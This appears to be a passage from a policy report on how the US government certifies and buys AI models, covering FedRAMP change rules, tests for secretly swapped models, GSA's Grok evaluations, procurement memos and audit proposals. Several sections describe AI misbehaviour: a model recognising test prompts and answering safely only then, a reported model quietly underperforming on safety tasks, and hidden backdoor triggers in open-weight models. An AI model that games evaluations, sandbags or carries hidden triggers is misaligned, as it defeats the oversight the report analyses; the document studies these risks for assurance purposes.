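The deadline for reporting an adaptive change runs from the day the provider finishes making it. If Harrow moves its customers to a new model over four weeks and then takes the full ten business days to report the change, the first customers will have used the model for six weeks by the time Harrow reports it. An agency that produces 500 summaries each working day could have 15,000 from the new model before it hears about the switch.

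The provider still chooses each change's category, and under FedRAMP's 2025 draft guidance, it doesn't need to consult an assessor if it calls a change adaptive. Under the 2026 rules, it has to keep records of how it decided and show them to FedRAMP on request. Existing services must follow these rules from January 1, 2027, with a grace period after that.

If every new AI model required advance approval, a model could fall well behind its successors during the review, which took months under the old system. FedRAMP gave up most advance approvals because of such delays. It now expects officials to account for the risk of later changes when they first authorize a service, so authorizing an AI model means accepting the behavior of versions that don't exist yet.

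Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) shows what a notice can involve. In July 2026 Anthropic added two tools to Claude for Government, one that writes software and one that works with files on an employee's computer. It prepared a formal change notification and a summary of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. Customers who sign a nondisclosure agreement can read both. These documents are useful to a security team, but a penetration test isn't designed to find the damage a file-editing tool can do, without any intruder, when it misinterprets an instruction.

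With companies like Harrow, the benefits agency also may not know whose model it is using. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP has listed on each product's Marketplace page the outside resources that the product relies on and how it uses them. From that page, the agency could at least learn which other company's changes it needs to watch.

### Detecting a swapped model from outside

Notices work only if the provider is honest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that secretly run a cheaper model than the one they bill for. They might use another model or a "quantized" copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less hardware. They might also make the switch for only some requests, so that no single answer reveals it.

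*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service with a copy of the real model that the tester runs locally. For each prompt, the tester generates many answers with the copy, scores them, and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If both are the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the ranks bunch together over many prompts, the service is running something else.

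*API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect partial substitution. It measures how unlikely each answer would be if it had come from the claimed model. Legitimate settings, such as the one that controls randomness, make the whole batch of answers more or less unlikely, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unlikely whatever the setting.

The reliability of any such test depends heavily on how many answers it uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester flags 5% of the real model's answers as odd and 50% of the substitute's, and that a dishonest provider uses the substitute for one request in ten. The tester would then flag 9.5% of that provider's answers, compared with 5% of an honest provider's.

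| Answers tested | Flags needed to accuse the provider | Chance of accusing an honest provider | Chance of catching the dishonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 48% |
| 500 | 35 | 3% | 98% |

The main obstacle is access rather than sample size, since a few hundred prompts cost very little. Both methods require the claimed model's own probabilities. Anyone can compute these for a model whose developer has published it, but for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the tester would need the developer's cooperation.

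A provider could also recognize the test prompts and answer only those with the real model. An agency could make this harder by writing the test prompts from old case files, which look like its ordinary work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests running the model in a sealed part of the processor that can prove to outsiders what software it is running. Providers would have to adopt this setup, which an agency could make a condition of purchase.

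The two statistical tests also treat changed instructions differently. *API-TAIL* treats a provider's default system prompt as legitimate and is designed not to flag it, while the rank-based test treats altered prompts as a deviation. The rank-based test is therefore better for an agency worried about something like Grok's extra instruction. Neither test would flag a new version that the provider openly announces, because the claimed model and the real one would match.

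### Why a good test result may not carry over to use

Even with the right model in place, a test measures its behavior on questions that tend to be shorter and tidier than real work, and the model may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety tasks without indicating this.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of one kind of request in ordinary use. If it recognizes 80% of the test prompts as tests and answers all of those safely, the measured rate will be 2%. Repeating the test would give the same result. The re-checks in Gujarat didn't have this problem because a chimney's emissions don't depend on who measures them. Checking a random sample of real conversations would avoid the problem, but the agency would have to protect the people whose files appear in them.

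### What GSA did with its test results

GSA does test how models behave. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies. An official told FedScoop that GSA runs three evaluations before a model goes on the platform. It checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well the model answers questions, and has testers try to make the model misbehave.

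Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that the team tests a model first with no system prompt, then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one. This is sensible because it helps separate the model's own tendencies from the effect of its instructions. Whitman also said that GSA approves "model families". If that approval covers later models in a family, it has the same weakness as a certificate that remains valid after the tested system has been replaced.

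Grok has the best-documented result. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Wired reported that a planned deal between GSA and xAI had fallen through. GSA's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the problem. Based on the results, GSA's data office decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. In September, GSA agreed to a price of 42 cents, available until March 2027.

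Five months later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described a more worrying report by a GSA team, which found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". GSA had kept Grok off USAi, the government's AI testing platform for federal employees, largely because of safety concerns, according to people familiar with the matter. But it left Grok on the purchasing schedule, and agencies could buy it for less than a dollar.

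Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had rigorously evaluated the model and followed its procedures. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can be acceptable with the right safeguards and unsafe without them. But an agency or contractor that builds its own tool on a model often writes the instructions itself, so some buyers could get a version without those safeguards. The 42-cent price could also lead agencies to adopt Grok before they have resolved their doubts about it.

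The Pentagon also had warnings about Grok. A classified National Security Agency review, under way or finished in November 2024, found security concerns particular to the model, and some parts of the Pentagon avoided it as a result. The Pentagon still gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as well as similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chief of responsible AI, whose team had circulated memos about Grok's safety, left in early 2026, partly over the low priority given to such concerns, according to the Journal's sources. The department said it looked forward to deploying Grok on its AI platform.

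In a letter that March, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok at all and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems the two agencies had found. Her questions show that a senator couldn't tell from the public record what the Pentagon had done with the agencies' results, though they don't show that the Pentagon did no testing.

FedRAMP's reviewers lacked the information to reach a judgment on GCC High. Officials had test results for Grok but reached different decisions from them. One part of GSA kept the model off a platform while another kept it on sale. More testing wouldn't resolve that disagreement unless an agency decided in advance which results would stop a purchase.

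In March 2026, GSA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced joint work on clearer and more consistent ways to evaluate models before agencies use them. GSA's chief information officer said in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* that individual agencies still have an "obligation" to vet models. Agencies can compare models side by side on USAi, but only those available on the platform.

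xAI has meanwhile sought a high-level FedRAMP authorization for Grok, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. FedScoop reported in April 2026 that this would mean meeting more than 400 security controls. xAI could meet all of them without changing how readily Grok complies with unsafe requests.

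## Conditions the US government now puts on buying AI

FedRAMP leaves agencies to assess the behavior of the AI models they buy, and the government has begun to write conditions on that behavior into its contracts. Two White House memos and a GSA contract clause already apply to purchases. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers.

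| Rule | What the vendor must show | Who checks | If the vendor falls short | Small vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (White House) | That the AI works for the agency's purpose | The agency, or the vendor with the agency watching | Depends on the contract | Same rules, but agencies should look for new suppliers |
| M-26-04 (White House) | Documents about the model and a way to report bad answers | The agency, mostly from the vendor's documents | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct the problem | Same rules, but resellers may have less to show |
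| GSA's clause | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, and protection of government data | Mostly the contractor, though the government may run tests | Suspension at any time, or termination | Duties depend on handling government data, not on size |
| Section 1513 (defense act) | Security against theft, tampering and insiders | The act doesn't specify | The act doesn't specify | No exemption, but requirements should fit the risk and the firm's task |

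### Tests on data the vendor hasn't seen

The strictest testing rule comes from White House budget office memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must secure the right to test an AI system regularly, for instance every three or six months. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use its own data, which should resemble the data in real use and stay hidden from the vendor. The memo covers contracts that agencies have put out to bid since September 30, 2025, and older ones when an agency extends them.

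For Harrow's tool, the benefits agency could set aside 500 old case files, run them through the tool twice a year and count the summaries that miss something important. Harrow couldn't tune the tool to these files because Harrow would never have seen them. A model would also have trouble detecting such a test.

But an agency may let the vendor run the tests "when most appropriate". The agency must then watch the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. Reproducible results can still mislead. Suppose 90% of the agency's files are typed and 10% are handwritten, and Harrow's tool makes serious errors on 1% of the typed files and 11% of the handwritten ones. Its overall error rate is 2%. If Harrow tests only typed files, it will report 1%, and anyone who repeats the test will get 1% too.

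M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet a performance standard before deploying a new version, and to go back to the old version if the new one fails. This would directly address the model changes that FedRAMP allows, but it is optional, and going back is possible only if the old version is still available. OpenAI doesn't offer its FedRAMP customers "legacy" models.

The memo does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors. It has no exemption for small firms. Agencies should look for new suppliers and avoid depending on a single vendor. This may help Harrow win a contract, but it doesn't help Harrow pay for testing.

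### Documents about bias

M-26-04 concerns the content of a model's answers. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Language models that agencies buy must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and must not favor "ideological dogmas". Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

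- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, the system or the training data, often called a model card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

Model cards often include test scores, but none of the four items has to come from an outside tester. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, a description of the content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One common bias test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics. The vendor might ask the model for the best case for a tax cut and then the best case against it, and compare the answers for length, tone and refusals. The vendor chooses the pairs, runs the test and reports the score.

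In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for allowing this kind of self-evaluation and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only "to the extent practicable". The criticism is fair, but a government-run test would raise a different problem because officials would decide which answers count as neutral.

Agencies should make the requirements "material" to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which covers only false statements that could affect the government's decision to pay. A vendor would take a legal risk by inventing a bias score, but probably not by truthfully reporting its score on an easy test.

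Harrow would have a harder time than the company whose model it uses. M-26-04 acknowledges that a firm reselling or building on someone else's model can get only as much information as the developer is willing to share. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

### GSA's clause and the vendor's own judgment

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. The June draft narrowed the government's license to use a contractor's AI and dropped some terms on safety guardrails, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. For now it is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use without formal rulemaking and can withdraw.

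Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to design and configure a model to give accurate, objective answers, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Because the standard covers effort rather than results, Harrow could meet it with a tool that often made mistakes, as long as it had tried sensibly to prevent them.

The clause fills part of the gap in FedRAMP's rules on changes by giving a contractor seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers worse. If the seven days start when customers first use the new model, the benefits agency would receive about 2,500 summaries from it before hearing of the change, compared with 15,000 in the earlier FedRAMP example. But Harrow has to notice the decline before it can report it. If the new model is better overall but worse on handwritten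 notes, Harrow may see only an improvement and, in good faith, send no notice.

Verifying compliance with the rest of the clause also depends heavily on what contractors report. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists the evidence: contract terms passed down to subcontractors, signed attestations from them, and records showing that the contractor vetted them. A contractor must also report its own material violations within 72 hours. These duties resemble CMMC self-assessment, but they produce no score that an inspector could compare with the real system.

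The government reserves the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Under the June draft, as Pullin and colleagues note, it would not have had to disclose its benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented vendors from training for the tests but also from knowing what they had to achieve. The government isn't required to run the tests, and an agency with no testers may never do so.

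Ending a contract can also be expensive for the agency. After a termination for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the value of the affected order toward the cost of decommissioning the system. On an order at the 42-cent price GSA negotiated for Grok, the cap would be about ten cents. On a $400,000 order, Harrow would owe at most $100,000. If removing Harrow's tool cost $300,000, the agency would have to pay the other $200,000, which gives it a reason to keep a bad tool.

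GSA made some concessions that help small firms. The June draft would have covered developers and service providers throughout the supply chain, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, a law firm alert by Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026). The final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, and it doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. But Harrow, with its staff of 60, would still have to vet its suppliers and collect their attestations because it is the main contractor. In its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT had warned GSA about the burden on small companies.

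### Security rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

The two White House memos do not bind the Pentagon's national security systems. Congress addressed defense suppliers separately in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the yearly National Defense Authorization Act. It orders the Pentagon to write a security framework that contractors must follow for the AI it acquires. The framework has to protect a model's weights (the numbers a developer sets through training), its training data, and the software used to test whether the model is trustworthy. It must also address insider threats, theft, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data.

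This covers more of a model's development than FedRAMP does, but it still concerns security rather than the quality of the model's answers.

Section 1513 doesn't specify who will check contractors. It directs the Pentagon to build the new framework on existing ones, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes this as a requirement to put the new framework into CMMC, but the wording gives the Pentagon more discretion. CMMC's third-party assessment phase is suspended, so an AI extension of CMMC built today would rely mostly on self-assessment.

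Small firms get no exemption, but the requirements should be tailored to the work, so a company that only hosts a model would not have to meet every requirement that applies to its developer. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favor speed. They quote a January 2026 strategy memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

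The act sets no deadline for the framework itself. The Pentagon only owed Congress a progress report by June 16, 2026.

Section 1533 of the act does cover how models perform. A Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing models by June 2027 and use it on all major AI systems by January 2028, two years after the act became law. If a developer replaced its model every six months, a system bought in December 2025 would be on its fifth model by then. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that "major" systems are those with at least 500 users a year. A system that helps 50 officers choose targets could therefore be exempt.

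Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 act in mid-October 2026. The House had passed its version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues report that the drafts cover AI purchasing and autonomous weapons, and Field (2026) adds that they include bans on certain sources of supply and frameworks for judging supply-chain risk. Until the two chambers agree on a text, the 2026 provisions remain the law.

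### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier whose products it considers open to sabotage or manipulation.

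Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

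The Pentagon has a good case for its position. Elected officials and courts, unlike a software company, answer to the public for how the military uses force. A commander who relies on Claude also needs to know that its maker won't object or change the model in the middle of a lawful mission.

Anthropic has a good case too. A model's developer may know better than its customers how often the model fails, and a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought from Google or OpenAI, which already had similar contracts. Declaring a supplier a security risk does much more harm than declining to buy from it, and the California court found that the government had given Anthropic that label to punish speech.

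The appeals majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic. Any company that hosts its own model can influence it after the sale, and someone at xAI apparently did so when Grok's instructions changed in July 2025. M-26-04 relies on this ability, since vendors face termination under it if they refuse to correct a biased model. The Pentagon's real concern is changes it didn't ask for, which it could address by requiring every vendor, whatever its views on weapons, to supply a fixed version and get approval for updates. Approval would slow improvements, but it would reduce the risk from all vendors, not just the one that had argued with the Pentagon.

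Meanwhile, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported on October 27 that civilian agencies could get a 40% discount on their Claude usage, with no minimum purchase. Claude for Government had reached FedRAMP's high level by July. An official comparing vendors could find Anthropic both certified for sensitive data and designated a security risk. The two decisions concern different questions, and neither measures how well Claude does the official's work.

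### When the buyer is also the certifier

In the GCC High case, agencies needed the product, which pushed FedRAMP toward approval. A buyer in a dispute with its vendor has the opposite incentive. If the same officials negotiate a contract and decide whether the vendor is safe, they can use an unfavorable safety finding as a bargaining tool.

This also makes honest findings less useful. Suppose 10 of 200 vendors are real security risks, and the government correctly labels nine of them. If it also labels two safe vendors by mistake, 9 of the 11 labels (82%) are right. If it instead labels 19 safe vendors because of disputes over terms, only 9 of 28 (32%) are right. Other agencies and companies that see a label can't tell whether it reflects a security risk or a dispute.

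These conditions may lead vendors to disclose less. M-26-04 requires agencies to ask for a vendor's acceptable use policy, where a company might rule out autonomous weapons. GSA's clause overrides any company policy that conflicts with it. A vendor that has watched the Anthropic dispute may write a vaguer policy or reveal less about its model's weaknesses, and agencies would lose information they need.

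GSA's clause gives officials considerable discretion. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with "performance issues", but the final clause lets it suspend a model at any time. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a better balance but warned that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and contractors may not either.

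There are still good reasons to let the buyer judge. The Pentagon bears much of the loss if a model fails, and it knows how it plans to use the model. Unlike a private assessor, it doesn't depend on the vendor for income. If the Pentagon abuses this power, courts can correct it, but slowly. Anthropic's dispute began in February, and nine months later the company was still waiting to learn whether the full appeals court would hear it. A company of Harrow's size might not be able to survive that long without the contract or pay its lawyers.

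### A model with no vendor to certify

All of these conditions work best when a vendor can answer questions and correct mistakes. An open-weight model may have no such vendor, because anyone can download the published weights and run the model without signing a contract.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

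If Harrow downloads one of these models and runs it on its own servers in the United States, the Chinese developer never sees the benefits agency's files. The developer also has no obligations to Harrow, and it won't sign an attestation or report a flaw.

Industry groups had raised this problem with GSA. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) said the June draft's duties for open-weight developers were unworkable, and ACT wanted an exemption for developers that host no service. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

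GSA mostly accepted that argument. Under the final clause, the developer isn't a subcontractor because it handles no government data, so Harrow alone is responsible for the model. GSA also decided that contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to developers of "fully open" models, who publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only published weights. M-26-04 is looser and exempts models that an agency gets under a free open-source license, though agencies should still check them before use.

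In some ways an open-weight model is easier to check than ChatGPT or Claude. Harrow can keep one version for as long as it likes and use a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to show that the file hasn't changed. An outside tester can run the identical model, and the statistical tests for swapped models become practical.

Testing is much less likely to find a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes a model misbehave because someone trained it to. If the phrase appears in one of every million ordinary requests, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including it. The benefits agency, at 500 summaries each working day, would encounter it by chance about once in eight years, but an attacker who knew the phrase could put it in a claim form at any time. Inspectors could also search published training data for the trigger, which is a good reason for GSA to treat fully open models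 differently.

Banning Chinese models would avoid the need to certify them. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defense act already bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek. American open models would remove the worry about Chinese control, but Harrow would still lack a vendor, because a developer that only publishes weights has no contract with it.

To enforce a ban, the government would also have to know which model is inside a product. Harrow's programmers might use a coding tool whose maker had retrained a Chinese model and renamed it. GSA's clause generally doesn't cover tools that a contractor uses only internally, but a ban that applied to federal contract work might. Harrow would have to ask the toolmaker where its model came from and would probably have to trust the answer. An investigator could compare the tool's answers with the original model's, but the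 retraining would have changed the probabilities that the tests for swapped models rely on.

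## How an assurance scheme for AI models could avoid these failures

On December 3, 2026, the White House published promises by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises add dates to a voluntary accord from September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company hires its own auditor and has to find one within four weeks, but there is no date for finishing the audits. FedRAMP and CMMC had trouble with vendors choosing their assessors and with deadlines that came before anyone had shown there were enough assessors.

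### Four existing proposals

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of leading AI companies (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 coauthors, proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including the models they use only in-house, and give each audit one of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and judge risks across the company. The top two levels are not feasible yet, but at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception.

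Graded levels would help an assessor that can see only part of a system. It could give a low assurance level and tell agencies how much it had taken on trust, whereas under FedRAMP it has to either endorse its client or refuse. Some of the plan's coauthors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain business from it.

The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a different approach, in which a government licenses private organizations to check AI developers. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers that passed such a check a defense against some lawsuits over harm from their models. The idea reached Congress in June 2026 in a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that licensed auditors would review whether developers follow their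 own safety frameworks and whether their precautions are adequate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the system, according to the Institute for Law and AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two later bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, also rely on independent verifiers.

A third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

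In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" outside evaluators (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and slower progress at the frontier generally (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

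Anthropic has already tried embedded evaluators. Six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have access like an employee's, and METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

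*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before METR's team moved in that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), partly answers the charge of closeness by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. GCC High's assessors never gave agencies a comparable warning. But Anthropic still decides whether METR may stay, and readers can't check the reasoning behind much of the report.

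| Proposal | Capture | Backlog | Small firms | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded audits (AVERI) | Some protection, though the company may still pay | Weak, because few people can do the work | Spares them, since it targets leading developers | Strong, because findings expire when the system changes |
| Licensed verifiers | Weak if developers can choose the most lenient one | Better, because private firms can expand | Depends on which firms need a verifier | Weaker, if audits come at fixed dates |
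| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | Strong against client pressure, weaker against political pressure | Weak, because it depends on federal hiring | Spares them | Strong, because tests come before each deployment |
| Amodei's plan | Some protection, but so far by the company's invitation | Weak, for the same reason as AVERI's | Spares them | Strong, because evaluators can see changes as they happen |

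None of the four deals well with backlogs. They protect small firms mostly by leaving them out, which saves Harrow the cost of an audit but gives the benefits agency no check on the tool Harrow builds. A purchasing scheme would have to cover Harrow too. Suppose agencies could buy an AI product only if the model inside it had a current certificate.

### Who chooses, pays and re-checks the assessor

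Randomly assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool worked in Gujarat as part of a set of reforms, and both could work for AI audits. An office with no role in buying AI, and so no reason to use a safety finding as a bargaining tool, would keep a list of qualified assessors and randomly assign one to each developer.

Assigning each assessor to a developer for three years would make better use of the time spent learning the developer's systems, but three years is also long enough for the assessor to become friends with the developer's staff. There may also be few assessors to choose from. If eight organizations are qualified and a developer has ties to three of them, the draw is among five. Gyges points out that METR works out of a research center that hosts some AI company staff.

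Developers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the office would pay the assessors. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a lighter rule that would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's reporting. This rule would stop a developer from withholding the fee after a harsh report, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time. The pool's weakness is that officials have to set the fee, and if they set it too low, assessors will skip tests.

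A government team would then repeat a random 20% of the tests without warning, so each developer would have to keep the tested version of its model in working order for, say, a year. Storing the model is cheap, but running it ties up expensive hardware. The team would also need access to secrets that developers would prefer to share with only one outside organization.

The same office should get every assessor's full report. A developer could redact the copy that agencies read, but the assessor would mark each conclusion that depended on the missing evidence, much as METR did. The developer would also no longer be able to end an assessment early. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a serious concern for any company whose secrets are held by a government office.

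The assessors also need supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Unlike The Cyber AB's income, this body's income should not depend on how many firms it accredits.

### Proving capacity before the deadline

CMMC set a date for mandatory certification without ensuring that there would be enough assessors by then. An AI assurance scheme could instead make certificates mandatory only after assessors have shown for six months that they can handle 25% more work than the office expects. To show this, assessors would have to report monthly figures on requests and waiting times, which CMMC lacked.

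Opponents could easily stop a scheme with a rule like this by keeping it short of assessors. FedRAMP's staff fell from 80 to 20 in six months, so the risk is real. A fallback date would limit it. If there were still too few assessors by then, certificates would become mandatory only for the most sensitive uses, such as deciding benefit claims, and the requirement for other uses would wait. The Pentagon's alternative for CMMC was waivers, which could have exempted contractors whether or not they held sensitive data.

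Developers would also enter in stages, with the most sensitive uses first. Within each stage, the office would assign test months by lottery so that developers didn't all apply just before the deadline. Early applicants need some reward for taking slots that would otherwise go unused. The scheme could start the term of an early certificate on the deadline, which CMMC does not do. The evidence behind that certificate would then be older than usual, which is acceptable only if the scheme also detects changes made after the test.

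### Certifying the model once

Harrow didn't train the model inside its case-search tool and can't explain how the model works. If the developer has a certificate for the model, Harrow could inherit that result and prove only that the parts it added meet the requirements.

| What needs checking | Who gets assessed | What Harrow does |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dangerous abilities, its refusals and the security of its weights | The developer, for each version | Nothing, if it uses a certified version unchanged |
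| The cloud that runs the model | The cloud provider, through FedRAMP | Choose an authorized cloud |
| The tool's instructions, document search and summaries | Harrow | Pass a short test on the agency's own files |

Suppose 300 small firms sell the government products built on other companies' models, a full model test takes 30 weeks of an evaluator's time, and each evaluator spends 40 weeks a year on tests after leave and training. Testing the model separately for each firm would take 9,000 weeks of evaluator time a year, so the government would need 225 evaluators. If each firm inherits the model's result and needs only one week of testing for its own product, 7.5 evaluators are enough for the product tests.

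The saving carries a risk: if the assessor misses a flaw in the model, the mistake affects all 300 firms, just as a mistake in a FedRAMP file affects every agency that reuses it. Harrow would also depend more on the developer, and could lose its contract if the developer let the certificate lapse. It would therefore need a grace period of a few months to move to another model.

Harrow could not rely on inheritance where it changes the model itself. Retraining a model on case files can weaken its refusals, even when nobody intends it, so a retrained model would need to repeat some of the safety tests. Developers of open-weight models may not apply for a certificate, so the pool could pay to test the most widely used models. Otherwise each firm would wait for another to pay, as agencies did with FedRAMP sponsorship.

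### Catching changes after the test

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. This is a better principle than FedRAMP's change notices. The paper also suggests combining occasional deep reviews with extra ones after big changes and automated monitoring in between.

Someone still has to decide which changes are big. The June draft defines both "material modification" and "substantial modification", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. However carefully Congress words these definitions, a developer that classifies its own changes will be tempted to choose the milder term.

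The assessor could instead settle the matter by testing the model on a hidden set of questions after every change, whatever the developer called it. Suppose the certified model gets 2% of the questions wrong and the assessor wants to know if its error rate has risen to 3%.

| Hidden questions | Errors that trigger a full re-test | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
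| 500 | 16 | About 5% | Under 50% |
| 2,000 | 51 | About 5% | About 90% |

The benefits agency's own test of 500 case files would therefore miss a change of this size more than half the time. Even with the larger set, a developer that made 20 changes a year would face about one unnecessary re-test a year.

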